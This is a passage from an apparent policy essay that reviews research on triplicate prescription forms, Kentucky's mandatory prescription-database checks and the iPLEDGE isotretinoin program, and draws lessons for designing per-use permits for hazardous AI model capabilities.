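Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing was the main cause of the lasting gap, meaning that the forms had to be in force when Purdue's sales campaign began. Indiana and Michigan had both ended their programs in 1994, and their overdose deaths grew almost exactly as they did in states that had never had the forms. If the forms had worked by teaching doctors to be careful with opioids, the two states should have kept some protection. The conclusion seems right, though two states are limited evidence for it.

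State size and urbanization do not seem to explain the gap, although four of the five triplicate states are among the largest in the country. The gap was larger when Alpert and colleagues compared these four with Florida, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan. It remained when they compared only large urban counties, and when they compared the triplicate states with states that had other kinds of monitoring program. No combination of five other states had such low growth in deaths in all three periods.

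The two groups differed in some ways unrelated to OxyContin. Suicides were already rising faster in the states without triplicate forms before 1996, although that trend did not shift when OxyContin launched. Because there were only five triplicate states, some other feature they shared could explain part of the result. This is a particular concern in the fentanyl years, when the illegal supply in each region mattered more, so the estimates for the first decade are more convincing than those for the last.

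There is also some doubt about which states count as "triplicate" states. *A Manufactured Tragedy* (Arteaga and Barone, 2023) suggests that the drug industry may have defined the term differently from Alpert and colleagues. One Purdue document mentions nine such states, perhaps counting every state with a paper-based system. If Purdue also avoided the additional states, the comparison understates the effect.

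Arteaga and Barone also tested the marketing explanation without relying on the forms. They compared areas with high and low cancer death rates in the mid-1990s, because Purdue first promoted OxyContin for cancer pain. Opioid deaths followed similar trends in both before the launch, but afterwards the high-cancer areas received more opioids and had more opioid deaths. This is good independent evidence that Purdue's marketing caused deaths, which makes it more plausible that avoiding the marketing prevented some.

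*Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* (Powell, 2025) extended the triplicate comparison to 2020 and found that OxyContin's launch raised overdose deaths across all demographic groups. Because Powell used the same five states, the result adds detail to the earlier comparison more than it provides independent support.

None of this work measures pain. In a Purdue survey, 14% of doctors in triplicate states mentioned using oxycodone products for moderately severe pain, compared with 37% elsewhere. Some of the patients who account for that difference were probably better off without the drug, and others probably had pain it would have relieved. The study doesn't measure how many were in each group.

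### New York adds sedatives

On January 1, 1989, New York became the first state to require triplicate forms for benzodiazepines, sedatives that doctors prescribe for anxiety, insomnia and seizures. The state wanted to stop diversion and was also worried about dependence. It estimated that 300,000 New Yorkers had taken the drugs for at least a year.

The state health department judged its own rule a success in *New York State's Regulation Placing Benzodiazepines on Triplicate Prescriptions* (1990), which covers the first year. The department suspected about 3,400 patients of diverting the drugs. They had been getting almost 250,000 prescriptions a year, or more than 70 each, and their use fell by 95%. Prescriptions from pharmacies suspected of being "pill mills" fell by 76%, and street prices rose. Emergency room admissions for benzodiazepine overdoses fell from 2,637 in 1988 to 1,617 in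 1989. There is no comparison with another state, but the 95% drop among suspected patients is unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the lost prescriptions must have belonged to people other than the 3,400 suspects. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that New York Medicaid paid 1.6 million benzodiazepine claims in 1988 and 633,194 in 1989, a fall of about 970,000. Even if Medicaid had paid for every prescription the suspects lost, those prescriptions would account for only about a quarter of the fall.

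By 1990, claims had fallen 70% from their 1988 level but spending had fallen only 42%, so the average claim rose from about $14 to $27. Higher prices or a move to costlier drugs could explain this, as could front-loading, in which doctors put more tablets on each form.

### Who lost the drugs

*A controlled study of the effects of state surveillance* (2004) compared 125,837 adults on Medicaid in New York with 139,405 in New Jersey, where the rules did not change. About a fifth of each group had received a benzodiazepine in the year before New York's rule. Use then fell suddenly by 54.8% in New York and stayed down, but did not change in New Jersey.

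Nearly 60% of the people who received benzodiazepines before the rule had shown no sign of potential misuse. People with such signs were somewhat more likely to stop taking the drugs, but access fell by a substantially larger proportion among people without such signs. These results can both be true if, for example, doctors became reluctant to start new patients on the drugs, since new patients had no record of misuse.

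Benzodiazepine use also fell among patients with serious diagnoses. Simoni-Wastila, Ross-Degnan and colleagues (2004), in *A retrospective data analysis of the impact of the New York triplicate*, studied 6,054 of the New York patients with conditions such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, epilepsy or panic disorder. Six months after the rule, their use had fallen by 48.1%. The largest fall, 59.9%, was among people with seizure disorders, who had some of the clearest medical reasons to take the drugs. The effects lasted through seven years of follow-up.

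The losses also varied by neighborhood. O'Reilly (2006) reports a study of Medicaid patients whose benzodiazepine prescriptions were appropriate. Those in mostly Black neighborhoods were 1.8 times as likely to have the prescription stopped as those in mostly white ones, and those in mostly Hispanic neighborhoods were 1.6 times as likely. *A Clinical Profile of Patients Affected by State Regulation of Benzodiazepine Prescriptions* describes 44 patients who came to one psychiatric clinic looking for benzodiazepines in the year after the rule took effect, most of them poor minority women.

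Some doctors switched their patients to other sedatives. *An Empirical Review of the Impact of Triplicate Prescription of Benzodiazepines* cites several reports that the use of less safe and less effective substitutes rose significantly, and that overdoses on some of them increased. It also describes patients with legitimate needs whose doctors abruptly stopped their benzodiazepines. *The Exclusion of Benzodiazepine Coverage in Medicare* describes meprobamate, an older alternative to benzodiazepines, as toxic, highly addictive and known for its overdose potential.

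Switching to other drugs seems to have been more common in nursing homes than among patients living at home. *Changes in prescribing patterns in long-term care facilities* found a substantial increase in alternative drugs in New York nursing homes, and no sign that residents had fewer adverse events. Among Medicaid patients living at home, the increase was modest, and Simoni-Wastila and colleagues concluded that many of their patients had gone from a benzodiazepine to no drug treatment. Going without treatment was therefore probably the more common problem for people at home, though switching to a more toxic sedative could be worse for an individual patient.

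### The hip fractures that didn't fall

Cutting benzodiazepine use among older people should have reduced falls and broken hips, because the drugs can upset balance and earlier studies had linked them to both, though not consistently. New York's rule offered an unusually good test, because it cut use by more than half almost at once and New Jersey could serve as a comparison.

In *Effect of New York State regulatory action on benzodiazepine prescribing* (2007), Wagner, Ross-Degnan and colleagues followed 51,529 Medicaid patients in New York and 42,029 in New Jersey from 1988 to 1990. All were 65 or older, according to Harvard Medical School. Benzodiazepine use in New York fell by 60.3% among women and 58.5% among men, but the risk of hip fracture did not change significantly in either state. Among patients who had been taking the drugs, the hazard ratio, a measure of relative risk, went from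 1.2 to 1.1 for women and from 0.8 to 1.1 for men, changes that could easily be due to chance.

The estimate for men in particular is imprecise enough that a modest effect could have been missed, and Wagner and colleagues had no data on doses. Still, a large benefit should have been visible after a cut of this size. Perhaps frail people are more likely to take sedatives and to fall, so the link in the earlier studies reflected frailty rather than an effect of the drug. Alternatively, the substitutes or untreated insomnia may have caused as many falls as the rule prevented.

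A later case provides similar evidence. Medicare's drug benefit excluded benzodiazepines from January 2006, partly in the hope of preventing falls. *Medicare Part D Benzodiazepine Exclusion and Use of Psychotropic Medication* cites a study of nursing home residents in several states, which found that use declined and hip fractures increased in the only state where Medicaid did not pay for the drugs instead. A result from one state is weak evidence that the exclusion caused harm, but it does not support the hope that it would prevent falls.

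### Why one form gave two results

The forms cut use by similar proportions in both cases. OxyContin distribution was more than 50% lower in triplicate states, and benzodiazepine use in New York fell by 55% to 60%. The two cases differed mostly in whose use the forms prevented.

The opioid forms were in place before OxyContin existed, so they kept many people from starting it and forced nobody off a drug they had been taking for years. New York introduced its benzodiazepine rule when as many as 100,000 residents had been taking the drugs for seven years or more, and their doctors had to decide quickly whether each patient's prescription justified using a form.

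The opioid forms also led Purdue to sell elsewhere, and the effects of that decision outlasted the forms by more than a decade. Doctors' reluctance to fill in the forms would have reduced prescriptions only while the forms existed. The New York studies describe no similar response from a manufacturer, and by 1989 benzodiazepines already had a large market.

Part of the contrast comes from what researchers chose to measure. The opioid study counted deaths but did not measure pain relief, while most of the benzodiazepine studies counted lost treatment. But benzodiazepine overdose admissions fell by 39% in New York's first year, and the five triplicate states may well have had patients in untreated pain whom nobody counted. I suspect the opioid forms would still look better if studies counted both benefits and harms, because the difference in deaths is so large, but the gap would be narrower.

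New York could also have applied the rule more narrowly. The health department already had a list of suspected patients and pharmacies, yet it imposed the form on every doctor and every patient. Washington State, which was short of money for its own program, required triplicate forms only from physicians it had disciplined for drug-related violations.

### Issuing permits for a model

An AI company could copy the timing of the opioid forms fairly easily by requiring per-task permits from the day it releases a hazardous capability. No researcher would then lose access they already depend on. If the company added permits a year later, the virologist might be halfway through an experiment when her access stopped.

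The triplicate forms' effect on the seller is harder to reproduce with AI permits. States issued the forms, and Purdue's 1999 budget included $750,000 for a program to influence the regulation of opioid prescribing in triplicate states. An AI company that issues its own permits can approve requests more quickly whenever it wants more sales, without lobbying anyone, so there is a case for having them issued by someone who doesn't profit from use of the model.

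A permit would also add less to the record than a triplicate form did, because the company that hosts a model can already log every request. It would mainly add the user's stated purpose. Records alone may not change behavior much. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, note that the earliest electronic databases, which collected prescription data from pharmacies without adding work for doctors, had minimal effects on prescribing. The paper forms worked largely because doctors disliked using them, and in New York this hurt patients with no sign of misuse the most.

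The company could adopt a less burdensome design, similar to Washington's, and require per-task permits only from users whose logs look suspicious. The virologist would keep her yearly approval. But the doctors Washington disciplined had already been caught, whereas a thief using the virologist's password might get what he wanted before his requests looked different from hers.

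## Kentucky's required database check before each prescription

Even when every supply requires a new prescription, a doctor may not know that another doctor prescribed the same drug to the same patient last week. A prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) addresses this with a state database of the controlled substances that pharmacies have dispensed, which doctors and pharmacists can check before prescribing or dispensing. Kentucky has run one since 1999, and in 2012 it became one of the first states to require doctors to use it. Opioid prescribing fell, and economists have since tried to determine whether doctors prescribed less because of what they saw in the database or because checking it was a nuisance. An AI company that reviewed each hazardous request would face the same question about its reviews.

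### What the database contains

Kentucky pharmacies must report each controlled drug they dispense by the end of the next business day, according to the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *Data Resource Guide* (2024). Each report includes the patient's name, date of birth, address and method of payment; the drug's strength, quantity and days of supply; and who prescribed and dispensed it. The state adds nonfatal overdoses from hospital records and drug convictions from the courts to this data.

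The reporting deadline matters because a patient can visit several doctors before the first prescription appears in the database. When the database opened, pharmacies reported only every 16 days, as Freeman, Goodin and colleagues (2015) recount in *Kentucky House Bill 1 Impact Evaluation*, a study the state commissioned. The deadline fell to seven days in 2009 and to one day in 2012.

A doctor who looks up a patient sees the controlled drugs that patient has received in the current year and the two full years before it. Doctors and pharmacists may look up only their own patients. Police officers and prosecutors may search the database for a genuine drug investigation, and licensing boards may search it when they investigate a doctor. Doctors can also look for prescriptions that someone else issued in their name, according to *KASPER*, the program's home page from the Kentucky Cabinet for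 Health and Family Services.

The records are mostly reliable, but in nearly all of their interviews, Freeman and colleagues heard about reports that merged the records of two people who lived near each other and shared a name and birth date. A police officer can check the original prescriptions before acting on such a report, but a doctor with a patient in the room usually can't.

### From a voluntary check to a legal duty

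In 2010, when use of the database was voluntary, only 27.5% of Kentucky's licensed prescribers had registered. House Bill 1, which took effect on July 20, 2012, made registration compulsory and required doctors to query the database before they first prescribed a patient a Schedule II drug or a hydrocodone product. The number of registered prescribers rose from 5,380 in June 2012 to 14,089 a year later, about 95% of those licensed. Prescribers made fewer than 100,000 queries in the month before the law and more than 350,000 in the month after.

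Pharmacists also had to register, but they could choose whether to query the database. Between 2009 and 2013, average annual queries rose from 21 to 26 per registered pharmacist and from 34 to 221 per registered prescriber. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from the duty to query, since registration alone changed pharmacists' use of the database very little.

Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Administrative regulations on prescribing or dispensing of Schedule II controlled substance*, a doctor must check the database before the first prescription and then at least every three months while treatment continues, not before every prescription. The law allows exemptions for emergencies, cancer pain, end-of-life care and the 14 days after an operation. Legislators eased the original mandate within a year. Doctors at first had to review all the available data on a patient, but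 from March 2013 only the previous 12 months, according to the University of Louisville's *HB 1 Update for Physicians*.

Besides querying the database, the doctor must examine the patient, write a treatment plan, discuss the risks and get written consent before a first prescription. These duties also take time, so a study of the mandate may measure their effects along with those of the query.

### How the Kentucky study separates hassle from information

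*Hassle Costs versus Information* uses a large insurer's claims from 2006 to 2016 to compare Kentucky with 34 states that had no mandate in those years. Alpert and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied the triplicate forms) identified 16 million emergency department visits by adults under 65 and recorded whether each patient filled an opioid prescription within three days.

Emergency departments are a good place to study the question because patients there can't choose a doctor known to prescribe freely. Doctors there usually have no record of what a patient has taken before, so they could learn a lot from the database, but they also have little time to check it.

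Before the mandate, 28% of these patients in Kentucky and 26% in the comparison states received an opioid. Prescribing was already falling faster in Kentucky, so the estimated effect depends on how one accounts for that trend. A simple comparison gives a drop of 5.2 percentage points. Adjusting for the earlier trend reduces it to 2.3 points, or about 9%, which is the estimate Alpert and colleagues prefer. They also compared Kentucky with a weighted mix of states that had closely tracked it before 2012, which gave a drop of 3.8 points.

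They then split the patients by whether they had filled an opioid prescription in the previous six months. About 62% of Kentucky's patients had not, so the database would show no recent opioids and give a doctor no reason to change her mind about prescribing. If prescribing to these patients fell anyway, the cause must be something other than the contents of the record, and the obvious candidate is the effort of checking the database.

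In the study's model, a doctor prescribes when the expected benefit to the patient, *v*, is at least as large as the cost of writing the prescription, *c*. The mandate adds search time, which raises the cost to *c′*. Patients whose *v* lies between *c* and *c′* now get no opioid, and the doctor doesn't look them up because she searches only for patients above *c′*. If the record shows recent opioids, she lowers her estimate of *v*, and some of these patients drop below *c′* as well.

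Patients with no recent opioids can lose a prescription only because the cost rose. Patients with recent opioids can lose one for that reason or because of what the doctor finds. Subtracting the fall in the first group from the fall in the second therefore leaves the effect of information. The changes, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Diagnosis | No recent opioids | Recent opioids | Difference due to information |
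|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | −1.5 | −3.5 | −1.9 |
| Fractures and kidney stones | No significant change | −3.3 | −4.2 |
| Low back pain, headaches, sprains and strains | −4.5 | −8.3 | −3.9 |

The differences don't match exactly because of rounding. Most visits were for conditions where it was unclear whether an opioid was justified, and these visits count only in the first row.

Prescribing to patients with clean records fell by 6.8%, so the hassle of checking the database reduced prescribing. Doctors also used the information they found there. Among patients who had recently gone to three or more prescribers or pharmacies, which can be a sign of "doctor shopping" for drugs, prescribing fell by nearly 9 percentage points, or 20%.

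### The 69% and the 31%

Information reduced prescribing by 1.9 points among patients with recent opioids, who made up 38% of visits. Averaged over all patients, that is a reduction of about 0.7 points (0.38 × 1.9). Prescribing fell by 2.3 points in total, so information accounts for 31% of the fall (0.7 / 2.3) and hassle for 69%.

A footnote in the paper gives a nearly even split, with information at 49.6%, but this figure deserves little weight because it averages shares calculated separately for each type of diagnosis. For fractures and kidney stones, the fall due to information was 4.2 points and the total fall was only 0.35 points, which gives a share of 1,200%. These diagnoses make up 6% of visits but contribute more than half of the 49.6%. Averaging the percentage points first and dividing once gives information a share of about 27%, close to the main result.

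The study's key assumption is that, within a diagnosis category, hassle deters doctors equally from prescribing to both groups of patients. The study would understate the effect of information if doctors took more trouble over patients with recent opioids because those patients were in worse pain. If doctors already had doubts about these patients, however, the hassle would have deterred more prescriptions to them, and the study would overstate the effect. Alpert and colleagues argue that such differences should be small among the borderline patients who lose prescriptions to hassle, because the doctor was only just willing to prescribe to any of them. That seems reasonable, but insurance claims can't confirm it.

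"Hassle" is also too narrow a label for the 69%, because the method counts anything that made doctors prescribe less to people with clean records, including the required treatment plan and consent form, or a new feeling of being watched. Alpert and colleagues expect the effect of feeling watched to be minor because the database had existed for years. Yet when Freeman and colleagues surveyed prescribers, 73.7% of respondents thought that the state was monitoring their prescribing more closely since the law. Although only 9.2% of prescribers responded, worry about monitoring could still be a substantial part of the 69%.

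Coincidence is hard to rule out because only one state in the comparison had the mandate. Alpert and colleagues tested for it by repeating the analysis as if each comparison state had passed the mandate instead. Kentucky's overall fall stood out in most versions of this test but not in the strictest, while its fall for back pain and similar complaints stood out in all of them.

### Fractures, back pain and the missing measure of pain

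The hassle of the check mainly reduced prescriptions that patients probably didn't need, which is the study's most encouraging result. For low back pain, headaches, sprains and strains, where medical guidance generally advises against opioids, prescribing fell by about 6 percentage points from 38%. For fractures and kidney stones, it stayed at about 64%, and the data rule out a fall of more than 1.4 points.

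New York's forms for sedatives had produced nearly the opposite pattern, with some of the largest losses among people with seizures. The results may differ because an emergency doctor can see a fracture on an X-ray and be confident that the search is worth her time. A database query is also a smaller burden than the numbered forms were.

Patients who still got opioids received about 3% fewer days' supply on average, so the doctors did not respond overall by writing larger prescriptions up front, as the Michigan surgeons had. An emergency doctor rarely has to deal with a patient who runs out, so she has less reason than a surgeon to prescribe extra.

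Insurance claims do not record pain, so Alpert and colleagues looked at what happened to patients over the following year. Patients who had started with clean records made about 15% fewer return visits to emergency departments, and long-term opioid use among the others fell by almost 3%. Prescriptions for other painkillers rose by 0.7 points, replacing less than a third of the lost opioid prescriptions, although many patients may have bought painkillers without a prescription. These results are reassuring but limited, because patients who went home in pain and never came back would also improve the figures.

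The checks also take up doctors' time. Alpert and colleagues cite an estimate that a family doctor spends 13.5 hours a year on queries, time worth $1,664. Many states are trying to reduce this by building the database into the software that doctors already use, and Kentucky now offers such a connection. If the requirement reduced prescribing mainly because checking was a hassle, easier access could partly undo the benefit. Alpert and colleagues calculate that removing all hassle would raise opioid prescribing for back pain and similar complaints by at least 2.8 points.

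### Information with little hassle

A randomized trial by a New York health insurer comes closer to testing the effect of information alone. *Impact of a Managed Controlled-Opioid Prescription Monitoring Program on Care Coordination* (2012) covers 754 members who had obtained opioids from at least three prescribers and at least three pharmacies within three months. Fewer than 1% of the insurer's opioid patients had done this.

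For 382 of them, the insurer wrote to every doctor who had prescribed the opioids and enclosed a list of each prescription with the other prescribers' phone numbers, so the doctors didn't have to log in anywhere or look anything up. For the other 372, the prescribers got only a general letter about prescription drug abuse and the insurer's services.

The insurer compared each patient's first month after selection with the twelfth. Patients whose doctors had received the list reduced their monthly number of prescribers by 0.24 more than the others did. Their monthly number of pharmacies fell by 0.19 more, and their monthly prescriptions fell by 0.26 more, or about one prescription every four months. The program took less than half of one employee's time.

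So information can change prescribing without much hassle, at least for patients whose records contain something worrying. But the trial has several limitations. A substance abuse counselor also made 330 calls to the prescribers of patients who kept reappearing on the insurer's list. Nearly 39% of the patients lost their insurance coverage during the year and dropped out of the analysis, leaving 462. The difference between the groups appeared only at about 12 months, which the insurer had expected because doctors often waited for the patient's next visit. Claims data also miss prescriptions paid for entirely in cash, so some patients may have hidden their purchases instead of stopping them. As Black, Khor and Demirkol (2020) point out in *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain*, the trial did not measure overdoses.

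*A Randomized Trial of Letters to Encourage Prescription Monitoring Program Use* reports less encouraging results from a larger trial in Minnesota. In March 2021, researchers working with the state's program randomized 12,000 clinicians who were prescribing opioids together with other drugs that make them more dangerous. Letters about a new duty to check the database raised the share of clinicians who searched it by 4 to 4.5 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least eight months, but prescribing of the risky combinations did not change significantly. Letters that only explained the risk and listed the clinician's own affected patients had no detectable effect on searches or prescribing.

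What the doctors already knew may help explain why the two trials differed. The New York doctors learned about prescriptions other doctors had written, while many of the Minnesota clinicians were probably reading about combinations they had prescribed themselves. Decision makers benefit most from a record of things that happened elsewhere.

Ukert and Polsky (2023) applied the Kentucky method to several states in *How Do "Must-Access" Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs Address Opioid Misuse?*. Using insurance data from 2010 to 2014, they found that only the broadest mandates reduced prescribing after emergency visits. Hassle again explained most of the initial decline, but information explained most of the decline in long-term outcomes. This qualifies the 69%, because hassle may prevent many prescriptions that would have ended within days anyway, while information affects fewer patients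 but more of those at risk of long-term use.

A mandate also has little effect if doctors ignore it. *Examining Statewide Opioid Prescribing Limits and Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Mandates* (Hoppe, Tolle and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,461 patients in a large Colorado health system during the first year of a state law. The law limited first opioid prescriptions to seven days for patients without recent opioids and required a database check before the second. Doctors kept to the seven-day limit for 78.5% of first prescriptions, but they documented the check, which nothing in the process enforced, for only 13.1% of second ones. Patients whose doctors checked did no better afterwards, but doctors probably checked the patients who worried them most, so this comparison can't show that checking is useless.

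### Doctor shopping and prescribing after the mandate

Freeman and colleagues found that the number of Kentucky patients who used at least four prescribers and four pharmacies within three months fell by more than half after the mandate. They didn't compare this figure with another state's, and the same law tightened the rules for pain clinics, several of which closed. The fall is still large enough that the database probably contributed.

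Statewide, opioid prescriptions fell almost 9% in the first year, after rising about 2% a year. Hydrocodone fell 13% and oxymorphone 36%, while morphine rose slightly. Stimulant prescriptions rose 8.6%, in line with their earlier growth, even though many stimulants are Schedule II drugs that required the same check. Freeman and colleagues take this as evidence that the law did not deter doctors from prescribing controlled drugs in general. It also suggests that the inconvenience of a query is not enough to stop doctors from writing prescriptions they have few doubts about.

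A third of the doctors who answered the survey said they prescribed fewer controlled drugs because of the law, and another 3.6% said they had stopped prescribing them. Among those who had cut back, the most common reason was the burden on their practice (22%), followed by being able to spot doctor shoppers (17.2%) and referring more patients to pain specialists (15.5%). The low response rate makes the exact figures unreliable, but the order of the reasons fits the Kentucky study. In interviews, some prescribers said compulsory use had turned the reports into a "mind-numbing routine", though others said that checking everyone removed the stigma of checking a few.

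### Overdose deaths and the shift to heroin

Studies that separate mandates from voluntary programs usually find that mandates reduce prescribing and signs of misuse. Evidence of fewer deaths is much weaker. Rhodes, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 22 studies for *The effectiveness of prescription drug monitoring programs at reducing opioid-related harms*. Two looked for changes in heroin use or opioid dependence and found none. Thirteen covered overdoses and similar events, but only two of those had significant results. One found fewer overdose deaths after a program began, and the other found more. Two studies of crime and diversion found no effect.

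However, these null results provide little evidence about mandates. The data in the review end in 2014, and most states that now have a mandate introduced it in 2012 or later, so the studies mostly measured databases that doctors did not have to check. An earlier review of 17 studies, which Black and colleagues summarize, found weak evidence that the programs reduced fatal overdoses, and it linked the reductions to features such as compulsory review. Three of the 17 studies found an increase in heroin overdoses.

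*Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic* (Balestra, Liebert and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence that people replace a lost legal supply of opioids with an illegal one. It compares states before and after they introduced electronic databases between 1993 and 2018, and finds that the databases reduced opioid prescriptions by 14%. Most of that reduction came from long-term users, some of whom then got prescriptions from doctors in other states. The number of people who reported using heroin rose by 9%.

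Deaths from common prescription opioids fell, but deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids such as fentanyl rose by about 14%, and total opioid deaths did not change. Balestra and colleagues estimate that for every six people who lost legal access to opioids, one started using heroin.

The one-in-six figure is uncertain because the surveys and insurance records behind it do not follow the same people from one drug to the other. The 14% drop in prescriptions is also surprisingly large for a group of programs that includes voluntary ones, which many earlier studies found ineffective. Results in this field depend heavily on how researchers classify each state's law and which start year they assign it.

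After Kentucky's mandate took effect in July 2012, heroin deaths, hospital stays and treatment admissions all rose, while those for prescription opioids declined. But Freeman and colleagues found that the heroin figures had started to climb well before then, apparently after Purdue reformulated OxyContin in 2010. The mandate therefore did not start the shift, though it may have added to it.

In *Opioid deprescribing*, Langford and Chiu (2025) conclude that compulsory use makes the databases more effective, but they also cite research linking the databases to heroin overdoses, undertreated pain and damaged trust between patients and doctors. They find that opioid use has declined across many countries without a consistent fall in opioid deaths. On balance, mandates probably reduce unnecessary prescriptions and doctor shopping, but there is no good evidence that they reduce total deaths, and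 some of the people they cut off probably move to more dangerous drugs.

### Catching bad AI requests or discouraging requests

If per-use review of AI requests worked like Kentucky's mandate, most of the reduction would come from users making fewer requests. The company would see hazardous requests decline and might wrongly credit its reviewers. It could test this by randomly assigning some approved users to a form that looks the same but leads to automatic approval. If their requests fell as much as everyone else's, the form would be causing most of the decline and the reviewers very little. The company would have to limit the test to its less hazardous capabilities, since nobody would be reading those forms.

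The hassle of checking the database improved prescribing in Kentucky because doctors were judging their patients' need, not their own, and gave up the prescriptions they thought least useful. A virologist applying for a permit judges her own need, and so does an attacker, who may want the answer far more than she does. She might drop a speculative idea to avoid a half-hour form that someone who has spent months planning an attack would fill in. The hassle would probably stop some curious or impulsive misusers, but otherwise it would deter casual researchers first.

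A scheme could copy part of Kentucky's arrangement by having someone else at the virologist's institution, such as the head of her laboratory or a biosafety officer, submit her requests. That person would bear the hassle, decide whether each task was worth it, and know things about her that the company doesn't. Junior researchers with busy supervisors would face delays, and the arrangement would fail if the supervisor were the untrustworthy one.

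The hassle of applying may also lose its deterrent effect faster with AI than it did with doctors. In Freeman and colleagues' survey, about half of the prescribers had an assistant request the database reports. Researchers and attackers can both get a language model to write a plausible statement of purpose in seconds. A permit that relies on taking up applicants' time would then deter hardly anyone, and any remaining benefit would have to come from what the reviewer learns.

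A reviewer who sees only one company's logs, like a doctor who sees only her own prescriptions, can miss what happens elsewhere. A user could ask one company's model for the first half of a hazardous project and another's for the second, or try a second company after the first refused. A shared record of permits and refusals for hazardous work would reveal both, and software could check it without adding any work for the applicant. The New York trial suggests acting on such a record only when it shows something unusual, as it did for fewer than 1% of patients in that trial.

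Even a shared record would not catch everyone. Doctor shopping shows up in prescription records because people who do it need a steady supply, but an attacker might need only a few answers and could have a clean record when asking for them. A thief with the virologist's password would be checked against her clean record. Kentucky's system also lets doctors check for prescriptions issued in their name, and a similar feature would be more useful against the thief. If the company sent the virologist a weekly list of the permits used from her account, she could spot the theft within days by spending a minute or two each week reading it.

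Reviewers can become careless too. A company that hosts a model can prevent what happened in Colorado by programming the model not to answer until a reviewer has opened the record, but it can't force the reviewer to read the record carefully. If nearly every request comes from an honest researcher, reviewers will approve hundreds in a row, and the work may become as routine as the database reports did for some Kentucky doctors.

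Some users would also leave, as some opioid patients did. A virologist tired of forms could switch to an open-weight model for part of her work. She isn't dependent on the hosted model as some patients were on opioids, so the one-in-six estimate is a poor guide to how many would switch. But switching would be much easier than buying heroin, since downloading a model is usually legal and free.

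## Authorization codes for each fill of isotretinoin and clozapine

Doctors in Colorado could skip the required database check because prescriptions went through without it. Two federal drug programs prevented this by requiring pharmacists to consult a central system before every fill. These programs are the closest drug equivalent of a per-use permit for an AI model. Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects, and its program, which is still in force, issues a new authorization number for each month's supply. Clozapine, a treatment for schizophrenia, can leave patients with too few white blood cells to fight infection, and pharmacists had to verify a blood count before dispensing it until the FDA abolished the program in 2025.

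### The FDA's power to set conditions

A 2007 law lets the FDA require a manufacturer to run a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) when a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. A REMS may require little more than a leaflet for patients, as the FDA's *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS* explains, but it can also restrict who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. Manufacturers develop and run the program, and the FDA approves it and reviews their regular assessments of it.

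iPLEDGE, the isotretinoin program, is the largest of these. According to the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), it enrolls more than 300,000 new patients a year and covers over 50,000 pharmacies. All isotretinoin manufacturers share one system, so a patient can't get a second supply by switching brands.

### From yellow stickers to authorization numbers

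The FDA approved isotretinoin in 1982 under the name Accutane. It clears severe acne that other treatments don't, usually in one course of 15 to 20 weeks. But taking any amount during pregnancy, even briefly, carries an extremely high risk of severe birth defects, such as malformed ears, eyes, brain or heart. Doctors have no accurate way to tell whether the drug has harmed an exposed fetus.

The early safety programs for isotretinoin relied on doctors to follow advice. From 1988 the manufacturer supplied warnings, consent forms and educational material, yet 36% of female patients of childbearing age started treatment without a pregnancy test. In 2001 it added a yellow sticker, which doctors put on each prescription to show the pharmacist that the patient had been tested and counseled. Well over 90% of prescriptions carried the sticker, but about 9% of the women whose prescriptions had one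 said they had not been tested.

According to *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?*, the FDA asked for something stricter because the stickers had limited success. Clozapine already had a strict program, but far fewer people took clozapine than isotretinoin. iPLEDGE fully replaced the stickers on March 1, 2006.

### One month in iPLEDGE

A patient who can become pregnant first needs two negative tests at least 19 days apart, and she must use two forms of contraception for a month or commit to abstinence. After that, every month of treatment follows the same steps under the rules in force when the FDA reviewed the program in 2023:

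1. She gives a sample for a pregnancy test at a certified laboratory.
2. Her doctor enters the result, confirms that she has had counseling, and records her two forms of contraception.
3. She logs in, answers questions about the drug's risks, and enters her forms of contraception herself. If her main method doesn't match the doctor's entry, the system withholds authorization.
4. The pharmacist asks the system for an authorization number, which it issues only if every earlier step is complete.
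5. She collects at most 30 days' supply, within seven days of giving the sample. If she misses the deadline, the pharmacist cancels the authorization and returns the capsules to stock.

Patients who can't become pregnant skip the tests and questions. They had 30 days to collect the drug, but their doctors had to confirm counseling every month.

Pharmacists almost always obtained the authorization number. In the five reporting periods from March 2017 to December 2021, the program confirmed that pharmacies had dispensed without one between 0.6 and 2 times per 10,000 authorized prescriptions. Some violations probably went undetected, but compliance was still far higher than with Colorado's database check.

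### What the system refused

In the last of those periods, which lasted about nine months, the system authorized 1.83 million prescriptions and recorded 2.93 million refusals. The FDA breaks the refusals down by reason:

| Reason for refusal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had not answered the monthly questions | 1,308,232 | 44.6% |
| Doctor had not confirmed counseling | 970,496 | 33.1% |
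| Patient had already received the drug | 257,152 | 8.8% |
| Prescription had expired | 121,046 | 4.1% |
| Patient was in a 19-day waiting period | 46,865 | 1.6% |
| Positive pregnancy test | 68 | 0.002% |
| All other reasons | 229,460 | 7.8% |

Only about one refusal in 43,000 was for a positive pregnancy test. This understates what the tests caught, because a patient who knows she is pregnant will rarely try to fill the prescription. The total number of refusals also overstates how many patients were delayed, since a prescription can be refused several times and still be filled the same day. Refusals rose by 59% in the year pharmacies got an electronic link to the system, probably because requesting an authorization number became easier. Even so, most of the people the system stopped had not finished their paperwork.

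The monthly questions caused the most refusals, and they don't seem to identify the patients at risk. The *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), from IPMG, the manufacturers' group that runs the program, reports that over 96% of patients who became pregnant passed on their first attempt, compared with over 95% of patients who did not become pregnant. The questions may still work as a reminder, but they could do that without blocking the prescription.

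### Pregnancies under iPLEDGE

The program's registry recorded between 182 and 189 pregnancies in each of the five periods, or fewer than one for every 1,000 patients who could become pregnant and received at least one authorization. The last period covers only nine months, so pregnancies per month had risen by then, but so had prescriptions. The rate stayed at about one pregnancy per 10,000 authorized prescriptions.

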